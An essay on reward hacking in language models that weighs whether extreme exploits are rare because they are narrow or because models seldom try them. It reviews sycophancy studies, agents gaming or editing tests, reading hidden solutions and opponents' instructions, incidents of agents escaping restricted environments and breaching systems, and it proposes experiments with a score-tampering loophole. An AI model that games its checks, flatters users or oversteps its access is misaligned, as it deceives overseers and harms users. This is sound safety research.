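If extreme exploits are rare mainly because the starting model never tries them, making them more likely at the start should often be enough for the model to learn them during training. This happened when Lyu and colleagues mixed known exploits into a model's fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues' scramble had a similar effect, and Hu and colleagues' documents probably did too.

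These results are evidence against the idea that training misses extreme exploits because they occupy small regions. They don't show that the regions are large, because none of the studies measured volume and a slope can lead training into a tiny region. The starting model explains the results without any assumption about volume, so volume may matter less for predicting what ordinary training will do.

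The size of the region could still matter for exploits that work only with very precise behaviour. If small changes in the weights destroy the reward, noise in training might push the policy away before it learns the exploit properly. The searches don't test this, because they score outputs that already exist. The gibberish gives limited evidence, since it was sensitive to changes in the text but nobody measured the effect of changing the weights.

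There is also little evidence about exploits that require a long chain of actions. The studies of judges and test files involve exploits that a policy can discover in one attempt, such as an empty answer or a few lines of code, so they are not evidence for or against the conjunction argument.

More rollouts make some extreme exploits easier to reach, as Liu and colleagues' late jump suggests. The effect of capability is less clear. When Li and colleagues repeated their MATH experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, and none collapsed. They conclude that the stronger policy exploits the judge less. But the small policy's median was 168, close to the larger policy's 164, and its much higher average of 655 came from a few runs that collapsed badly. If half of all runs collapsed, three runs would all avoid collapse by chance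 about one time in eight.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, several of the most capable models readily copied the hacks, while most of the smaller ones almost never did. Greater capability may therefore enable models to use more exploits, but it doesn't make them do so. GPT-5.5, also among the most capable, hacked in less than 1% of its submissions.

If training doesn't produce an extreme exploit, that should reassure a developer only about that combination of starting model, grader and training length. A small policy happened not to imitate chat formatting in 8,000 answers per run, so Omni-Judge didn't fail. A policy that occasionally imitated it could make the same judge fail under the same reward.

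## Deployed systems: the same faults across laboratories

Chatbots from many AI companies flatter users and go along with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy, and coding agents from many companies game the tests that grade them. These products are far from independent samples of what training can produce, because the companies share much of their data and many of their methods. This weakens the case for the broad view, even though a fault found in separately trained models would otherwise seem like better evidence than the same fault in ten runs from one starting model.

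### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

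Flattery was therefore a mild exploit of the new reward, and changing the mix of rewards was probably enough to make it much more common. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the reward change. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is similar. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants. They also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, and that preference models, which predict human ratings, often scored such answers higher. Any company that trained on these preferences would reward its model for agreeing with users.

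In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test this explanation on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

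Much of the sycophancy came from earlier stages of training. On a benchmark of personal advice, fine-tuning on example answers raised sycophancy scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. On opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral, pretrained models sided with the user more than 70% of the time even before any fine-tuning.

These models were already likely to flatter users before preference training, so the exploit was easy to reach. We can infer little from them about how training would proceed from a starting model that never flatters anyone.

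This doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The preference training that Yang and colleagues studied uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the model can't find new exploits by trying them. In OLMo 3, a later stage of reinforcement learning raised agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%, a much larger change than preference training had made. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' data, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, consistent with Sharma and colleagues' result.

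### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy was still common in the leading models of 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from seven companies on 390 conversations in which a language model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

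These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy. They also wrote two versions of each conversation, and if a DeepSeek model failed on only one, they kept that version.

Instructing the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in all of them. The failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini and from 27.4% to 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instruction did not change the weights, so whether a point in parameter space counts as sycophantic can depend on the prompt. An estimate of the exploit's basin volume would have to specify the prompt.

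*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and also found the fault in several families, with rates of 40% for Mistral models, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. This ranking is very different from the other study's, in which a Gemini model had the highest rate. The tests and model versions differ, so the two results don't conflict, but neither rate is a stable property of a company's training. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, and Gemma's rate is almost three times Gemini's.

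More capable models were less sycophantic in the 17-model comparison. If that pattern holds more widely, stronger optimisation doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy. However, the companies with the most capable models may also work hardest to remove it.

### Gaming tests

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR figure for GPT-5 of 18 hacks in 789 runs (2.3%). We can't infer an improvement from these numbers, because the second also covers a different set of tasks.

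A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model in METR's tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of the length of task it can handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

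These three models all come from one company. Gabor and colleagues compared ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on *EvilGenie*, their benchmark of programming problems with editable tests, using the same agent software for each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the others on problems with sound tests, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than Claude did on problems whose tests rejected some valid answers.

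Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in hacking rates over time. Rates fell among successive Anthropic reasoning models, but the researchers can't rule out that the hacking has moved to harder tasks, since models hack less on problems they can solve.

How often a model hard-codes answers can depend as much on the test as on the model. In Gabor and colleagues' separate trial of the companies' own coding agents, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems with flawed tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 on three. *ImpossibleBench*, which makes the tests contradict the task, found rates of about 0% and 5% for the same two models on problems from the same source. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer when it is correct but not the expected one than when it is wrong.

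### Planted exploits

Roth and colleagues planted exploits in text games and automatically recorded when a model used them, so they didn't have to judge what counts as a hack. The model could look through a simulated file system. In some games it could read a file with the solution or exploit a bug in the rules. In two-player games it could read its opponent's instructions or add text to them.

They tested 12 models in sequences of three games. The share of sequences with at least one hack, averaged over the four exploits, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows one model from each of seven companies, with the average for all 12 models in the last row.

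| Model | Exploited bug | Read solution | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 7.2% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32% | 56.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 12% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 1.8% | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28% | 10% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
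| All 12 models | 34.8% | 12.7% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

All 12 models exploited the bugs at least some of the time, but seven never edited their opponent's instructions. How widely an exploit recurs across companies therefore depends on the exploit, and how often a model uses one exploit is a poor guide to how often it uses another.

Some of these hacks may be innocent. The prompt didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues note that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But for most models and games, hacking became more common as the games got harder, as we would expect if models turn to exploits when honest play fails. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

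In another experiment, five models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. Two of them never read the solution file. The other three often played several games before first reading it, and after that they almost always read it again.

This looks like the discovery and amplification that happen in reinforcement learning, but it came from the model's memory of its earlier games, not from any change to the weights. Short tests can therefore miss an exploit. If a model has a 10% chance of finding the exploit in each game, it will find it in about 27% of three-game sequences and 65% of ten-game sequences.

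### OpenAI's incident reports

Only some of the incidents in OpenAI's 2026 reports were reward exploits. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes the company's August report on agents that misbehaved during internal tests. Some agents escaped restricted environments and tampered with company systems. Others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which is the clearest case of a reward exploit among these incidents.

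The August report also covers how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, in July. OpenAI lists reward hacking as one of four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour. Its technical report on the incident calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations" and discusses agents that use unintended tools to gain an advantage. The breach was therefore at least partly a reward exploit, and much more elaborate than hard-coding an answer.

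In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents breaking rules, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Breaking rules isn't enough to make these ten incidents reward exploits. An agent that reads medical data without permission is exploiting its reward only if doing so raises its score.

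The Hugging Face breach shows that capable agents can carry out long, harmful sequences of actions that nobody asked for. This weakens the argument that such sequences are too improbable to occur. But the breach is one episode at one company, so it doesn't show that extreme exploits recur across laboratories or that training usually ends in them.

### Why six companies are not six observations

Suppose that n laboratories each train a model, and that the outcomes at any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of their results is then only as informative as this number of independent results:

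n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If observations from six laboratories had a pairwise correlation of, for example, 0.8, they would count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent observations. Adding more laboratories would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. With a correlation of 0.3, the six would count as 2.4.

Finding the same fault in every laboratory's model is much weaker evidence that the fault is widespread if the outcomes share a cause. Suppose the fault would arise in half of all the ways someone could train a model. If the six laboratories' outcomes are independent, all six models will have the fault only 1.6% of the time, so seeing it in all six would be strong evidence that the true share is higher than half. If instead one shared cause decides all six outcomes together 80% of the time, and they are otherwise independent, the correlation is 0.8 and all six models will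 have the fault about 40% of the time.

Similar pretraining text is one likely shared cause. Yang and colleagues tested raw pretrained models from three developers, and the models sided with the user on 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1% of opinion questions. We would expect such similar rates if the models had all learned from similar writing on the web, though the format of the questions may partly explain the match.

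Companies also train their models on one another's outputs. Yang and colleagues report that leading commercial models wrote a sizable portion of the example answers used to fine-tune the open models. Those commercial models had already been through preference training, so an open model could inherit sycophancy that first arose from another company's reward. OpenAI also fine-tunes on answers written by people or existing models. Test-gaming spread the same way when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a few of which contained cheating.

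The rewards are similar too. Most developers now follow nearly the same sequence of training stages, and many use human preferences for conversation and automatic tests for code. If two companies reward agreement and both of their models become sycophantic, this shows that rewarding agreement tends to produce sycophancy, but not that training with a different reward would.

### What the public record leaves out

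Companies differ in how much they disclose. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR searched public documents and found 24 incidents described in enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list, so these counts don't show how often one company's models misbehave compared with another's.

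Companies that report incidents may still leave some out. According to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum until Reuters reported it.

Researchers also tend to look for faults they already know about. They test each new model for sycophancy because earlier models had it, and may never test for a fault that only one company's model has. As a result, faults look more universal than they would in a random sample.

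Release tests distort the record in the other direction. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems of this kind.

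Such tests can hide how often training finds an exploit. Suppose that 60 of 100 trained models are strongly sycophantic and the company's tests catch 90% of those. The company could then release 46 models, of which 6 would be sycophantic, a rate of 13% compared with 60% among all the trained models. Counting faults in released products is therefore a poor substitute for measuring hit rates across seeds.

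### What recurrence can support

The same mild exploits recur across companies, which is good evidence that they are easy to reach from present starting models with present rewards. The correlation between companies matters little for this claim, because future models will probably start from similar text and learn from similar rewards. The correlation matters much more for predicting what would happen with a very different starting model, or with a reward that doesn't favour agreement.

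We can't infer the exploit's basin volume from its recurrence across companies, for the same reason that we can't infer it from hit rates across seeds. The companies' models also have different architectures and numbers of weights, so they don't share a parameter space, and finding the same behaviour in six of these spaces doesn't show how much of any one it fills.

The recurrence of flattery and hard-coded answers does not show whether training would find an extreme exploit such as reward tampering. The absence of extreme exploits from released products is also weak evidence that they occupy narrow regions of parameter space. If six companies start from similar models, use similar rewards and hold back the worst results, six products without extreme exploits may amount to little more than one observation, and release tests may explain why the exploits are absent.

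## Experiments that would decide the question

Most evidence so far concerns mild exploits, and each study measures only one or two kinds of breadth. Five experiments could settle much more of the dispute if they tested both a mild and an extreme exploit and compared them with honest behaviour from the same starting model.

All five experiments could use one sealed coding environment with two loopholes. The mild exploit is to overwrite the function that tests the code, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The extreme exploit takes five actions in a fixed order, such as finding the file that stores the scores, unlocking it and changing an entry, and earns no reward until the last one. Researchers can set each exploit's reward equal to that of honest work when comparing the shapes of the two regions, and higher when testing which behavior training produces.

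### How many runs are enough

If an exploit never appears in n independent runs, its hit rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 26% for 10 runs. (The 28% given earlier for 10 runs comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) Ruling out a hit rate of 5% takes 59 runs without a hit, and 1% takes 299.

This many runs is feasible with small models. Deng and colleagues used about 49 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for each run of a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 59 runs would take about 2,900 hours and 299 runs about 14,700, compared with roughly 9,000 for all 325 of their runs. With their 0.6-billion-parameter model, 59 runs would take about 800 hours.

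Comparing two hit rates also takes more than the ten or so seeds per setting that Deng and colleagues usually ran. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 90%, researchers need about 20 runs of each kind, and for 70% against 90% they need about 62. With ten seeds per setting, they can show that an exploit is common but not that it is rare.

A simulator can replace some of these runs, but not the most important ones. Deng and colleagues built one that tracks how often a model hacks on each problem and how a reward on one problem changes the model's behaviour on the others. The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs were off by 23.5%. But it replaces any initial probability of zero with a small positive number, which builds in the assumption that every exploit will eventually turn up. For extreme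 exploits, that assumption is in doubt.

### Equal noise on matched policies

The most direct test of sharpness is to damage honest and hacking policies equally and see which loses its reward first. Researchers would train the hacking policies with a loophole open and the honest ones with it closed. They would then pick pairs that earn the same proxy reward and have moved equally far from the starting model, both in their weights and in KL divergence. Write J for the average proxy reward, θ₀ for the starting model and θ for the trained one. After adding noise ε of size σ, the share of the gain that survives is

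(J(θ + σε) − J(θ₀)) / (J(θ) − J(θ₀))

Researchers would average this over many random draws of ε and find the noise level at which the average falls to one half. If exploits occupy narrow regions of parameter space, that level will be clearly lower for hacking policies than for honest ones.

If noise turns a hacking policy into an honest one, the policy keeps its reward even though the exploit is gone, so reward alone could mislead. The researchers should also record what the noisy copies do. They should add the same noise to the starting model to see how much of the drop in reward comes from general damage to its ability to write code. Random noise rarely points in a direction where reward falls steeply, so they should repeat the test along the steepest direction they can find.

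The experiments should also control for randomness in the outputs. Khalifa and colleagues' hacking 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, but 85.0% of the time with ordinary sampling. Their hacking 3-billion-parameter model stayed near 60% under both methods. A comparison using only one method could therefore confuse sensitivity to parameter changes with sensitivity to sampling.

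Comparing one honest policy with one hacking policy wouldn't be enough. In a memory task, Huang and colleagues found networks that all had more than 99.9% accuracy, but some recovered less well than the original when the researchers disturbed their internal state. Chance alone would completely separate four honest policies from four hacking ones only 2.9% of the time, so four of each is a bare minimum.

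Problem difficulty may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that image classifiers generally became more sensitive to changes in their weights, even along fairly flat directions, as the number of classes grew. An honest policy has to solve hard programming problems that a hacking policy avoids solving, so the honest policy may be more sensitive to weight changes than the hacking policy on hard problems and less sensitive on easy ones.

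Ackermann and colleagues did part of this experiment by shifting the weights of each checkpoint in 32 random ways. But they compared different stages of one run, which differed in reward and in distance from the starting model, and they had no matched honest policy. The post on GPT-2 agents that repeated "Nietzsche" compared hacking agents with honest ones, but the hacking agents could earn far more reward.

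### Changing how often the model tries the exploit

Researchers can separate the effects of geometry and discovery by varying the initial exploit probability p and checking whether hit rates follow the discovery formula. They would fine-tune copies of one model on datasets of equal size with different shares of exploit examples, aiming for values of p from one in a million to one in a hundred. They would then train each copy with the same reinforcement learning setup over many seeds.

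The lowest values of p are hard to measure. Deng and colleagues sampled their starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, about a million samples in all. If an exploit never appeared in that many samples, p could still be about 3 × 10^−6. Fortunately, the formula depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of rollouts, so shorter runs move the interesting range to values that researchers can measure. With 10,000 rollouts, the expected hit rates are:

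| Initial exploit probability | If one appearance is enough | If takeover needs ten appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.001% | 9.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Researchers don't know in advance how many times an exploit must appear before it takes over, but they can estimate this by fitting the curve to the mild exploit. They would then check whether the extreme exploit, with the same p and the same reward for success, falls on that curve. If it falls far below, something other than discovery is limiting it, and narrowness is a good candidate. If it falls on the curve, its rarity in ordinary training needs no geometric explanation. Results well above the curve at very low p would favour the broad view, because training would be finding routes to the exploit that the starting model hardly ever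 takes.

The number of runs matters most when p is small. Suppose one appearance is enough and p is 0.001%. Even if the formula were right, ten runs would contain no hits 37% of the time, while 59 runs would contain none only 0.3% of the time.

The probability has to count only successful exploits. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models' early attempts to rewrite tests failed because they wrote checks that their own programs couldn't pass. The later version that worked just printed a message. This experiment would need to label attempts and successes separately, as Jiang and colleagues do.

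Two models with the same p can still turn out differently. In an idealised example by Moya and colleagues, runs began with the same pass rate and the same share of hacks among accepted answers. Hacking took over early in one version and never became evident in another, and the only difference was how the rejected answers were arranged. Researchers should therefore create each value of p with several different sets of fine-tuning data. They should also define a takeover beforehand. Wang and colleagues, for example, date the onset from both the gap between proxy and true reward and the share of high-scoring outputs that show the shortcut, using 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance.

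Existing results cover parts of the range. Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) as evidence that the initial hacking rate helps predict the onset, although it didn't determine the onset in Deng and colleagues' own runs. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples only from 5% to 20% and didn't report repeated seeds. Lyu and colleagues came closest. They planted 14 exploits at different rates, but studied which exploit took over first, not how the hit rate changes over several orders of magnitude. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit would provide a natural spread of initial probabilities if someone measured them all.

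### Starting at the exploit

Training might miss an extreme exploit because the exploit is hard to find or because it is unstable once learned. Researchers can tell these apart by teaching a model the exploit through demonstrations, then continuing ordinary reinforcement learning without them. The exploit is stable but hard to find if the model keeps using it, and unstable if the model stops.

The experiment could easily give a false positive. GRPO doesn't update the model when every attempt in a group earns full reward, so even a fragile exploit would appear to persist if the model always used it. The models should therefore start with a mixture of behaviours, for example using the exploit in 10%, 50% or 90% of attempts. Adding a small amount of noise to the weights at the start would also show whether training repairs the exploit after damage.

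The exploit's reward has to allow for failed attempts. If a five-step chain succeeds only 33% of the time, each success needs about three times the reward of honest work that always passes. Otherwise, training would favour honest work because its average reward is higher. By varying the exploit's reward, researchers could measure how much extra reward it needs to persist in training, which is more informative than a yes-or-no result.

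The demonstrations can also create a false impression of instability. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on a difference in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Exploit demonstrations should therefore match honest ones in length and format, and a second group of models should learn honest solutions from demonstrations and go through the same training.

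*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something close to this experiment in reverse. After a model had learned to hack, the researchers trained it on the true reward for 80 steps. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but its tendency to reason about exploits when asked directly hardly weakened. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the original starting point.

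This suggests that an exploit can disappear from a model's behaviour yet remain very easy to relearn, so researchers should keep training long after it seems to have gone. The result doesn't show whether an extreme exploit would be stable, because ordinary training had found this one and the model left it only when the reward changed. Ten runs would be a reasonable start for the missing experiment. If the exploit survived in all ten, we could be 95% confident that it would survive in at least 74% of such runs.

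### Estimating volume and λ

Weight noise measures how quickly reward falls, but the theoretical argument about breadth is about volume, or its scaling exponent λ. The standard method of estimating λ, the local learning coefficient, sends a sampler on a random walk around the trained weights w*. At each step the sampler moves to reduce the loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights gently back toward w*. The estimate is

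λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how far the sampler moves from the solution. A broad solution has a low estimate because the loss stays low as the weights change. The basic theory sets β to 1/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often choose other values because the sampler then works better.

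For this experiment, the loss would be regret measured in proxy reward, as in the theory by Elliott and colleagues. They could calculate regret exactly because their grid had only 14,520 states. With a language model, researchers have to estimate it from rollouts, and the formula for λ̂ multiplies any error by nβ, which is about 8,700 at n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n. If a policy passes 95% of the time and researchers estimate its pass rate from 10,000 rollouts, the typical error is 0.2 percentage points, which shifts λ̂ by about 19. Reducing the shift to 1 would take about 3.6 million rollouts.

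A different estimate uses the variance of the loss during the walk. Adding a constant doesn't change a variance, so this estimate doesn't require a precise value for the loss at w*. But random errors in evaluating the loss inflate the variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) develops a correction for these errors and tests it on two toy losses, with one and two weights, and on the training of deep networks. A correction of this kind seems essential for rewards estimated from rollouts.

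The sampler also adds errors. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights, for which they could calculate the true λ. The plain sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its walks also broke down. RMSPropSGLD, a version that adapts the step size for each weight, did best overall.

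The samplers' biases depend on the kind of solution, which is a serious problem for comparing exploits with honest behaviour. Plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate solutions (lowest λ) but was accurate at more typical ones. RMSPropSGLD gave estimates that were too high at the typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland could study these typical solutions only in networks of about 10,000 weights. If an exploit and honest behaviour differ in degeneracy, the sampler could exaggerate the difference.

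Nobody knows the true λ of a language model, so researchers can't check these errors on one. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tried the samplers on a small four-layer language model, they could judge only whether the estimates were stable and consistent. RMSPropSGLD was more consistent, and it failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. The models in most reward-hacking experiments have 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, 6 to 80 times as many as the largest networks whose true λ is known.

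The order of the estimates is therefore more reliable than their values. At equal reward, Watanabe's formula turns a difference of 1 in λ into odds of 100,000 to 1 when n is 100,000, so an error of 19 in λ would make any calculated odds meaningless. The order is more credible if two samplers and the volume method of Scherlis and Belrose all produce it.

The honest policy also has to be at a local maximum of the proxy reward. If the reward increases from honest behaviour toward the exploit, the sampler will follow the falling loss toward the exploit, and the estimate can even be negative. Setting the two rewards equal reduces this risk. Both policies should also have trained for the same length of time after their behaviour settled, because Elliott and colleagues saw λ̂ fall gradually during the last stage of training while the policy hardly changed.

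Their work comes closest to this experiment, but it compared successive stages of training rather than comparing an exploit with an honest policy of equal reward. In the last stage, its estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 85 across runs. With that much variation, researchers would need about 12 policies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 100 in λ.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest another measurement, the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This measures the basin of attraction directly. To estimate it for an exploit, researchers could make many copies of the starting model, add different noise to each, train them all and count how many end up hacking. Each copy needs a full training run, so this would work only for small models.

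### Tracking the search-training gap

The gap between the rewards found by direct search and those reached by training is hard to interpret in a single experiment, but its trend across experiments could be informative. Researchers would train models of several sizes from one family against the same grader, with perhaps 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million rollouts. They would run the same search with the same computing budget at every size, and require it to produce one policy for all the tasks, as training must.

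A shrinking gap is not enough to support the broad view, because larger models also get better at honest work. The researchers would have to record the true reward and check whether training learned the exploits that the search found. They should also estimate how often each exploit appears in the rollouts. If training fails to learn an exploit that earned extra reward hundreds of times, that is real support for the narrow view, whereas failing to learn one that never appeared is a failure of discovery.

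Researchers should search through weights as well as outputs, since the dispute is about parameter space. Huang and colleagues' method could be adapted for this because it can steer toward any differentiable goal, but it would have to let the proxy reward rise instead of holding it constant. The method explores only the region connected to its starting point, so a failed search would not rule out an exploit elsewhere.

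Li and colleagues compared search and training on the same judges, but mostly with one small policy and 8,000 answers per run. Deng and colleagues varied both the model size and the number of rollouts, but did not search directly. The largest runs would need a lot of compute. At Deng and colleagues' average of about 2,100 rollouts per chip-hour, 10 million rollouts would take about 4,700 chip-hours, and probably more for larger models.

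### Results that should change minds

The two views make different predictions in all five experiments:

| Experiment | Broad view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight noise | Hacking policies keep at least as much of their reward as honest ones | Extreme hacking policies lose half their gain at clearly lower noise |
| Initial exploit probability | Extreme exploits match or exceed the hit rates of mild ones at the same probability | Extreme exploits fall far below the curve that fits mild ones |
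| Starting at the exploit | The exploit survives in nearly every run | The exploit disappears in most runs, although it pays more than honest work |
| Volume and λ at equal reward | The exploit has the same or lower λ, and at least as much volume | The exploit has higher λ and less volume |
| Search-training gap | The gap shrinks with size and rollouts, because training finds the exploits from the search | The gap stays open even for exploits that appear often in the rollouts |

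People who hold the narrow view should give up its geometric part if extreme exploits follow the same discovery curve as mild ones and survive once a model has learned them. These people could still expect extreme exploits to be rare, but only in models that seldom try them. This rarity would be much weaker protection, because a hint in the training data or a more capable model could remove it.

People who think high-reward exploits occupy broad regions should change their minds if models that start at an extreme, high-reward exploit usually lose it during training, and if hacking policies also prove much more fragile under noise than their matched counterparts. The recurrence of hard-coded answers and flattery would then be no reason to expect reward tampering, even in very long runs. If only the noise experiment went against them, they could reasonably reply that training also reaches and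 keeps sharp solutions.

An estimate of λ shouldn't settle the question until someone has tested the estimators on language models where the correct answer is known. If λ differed greatly between the policies but their hit rates were identical, that would count against using volume to predict what training does, whichever policy had the larger volume.
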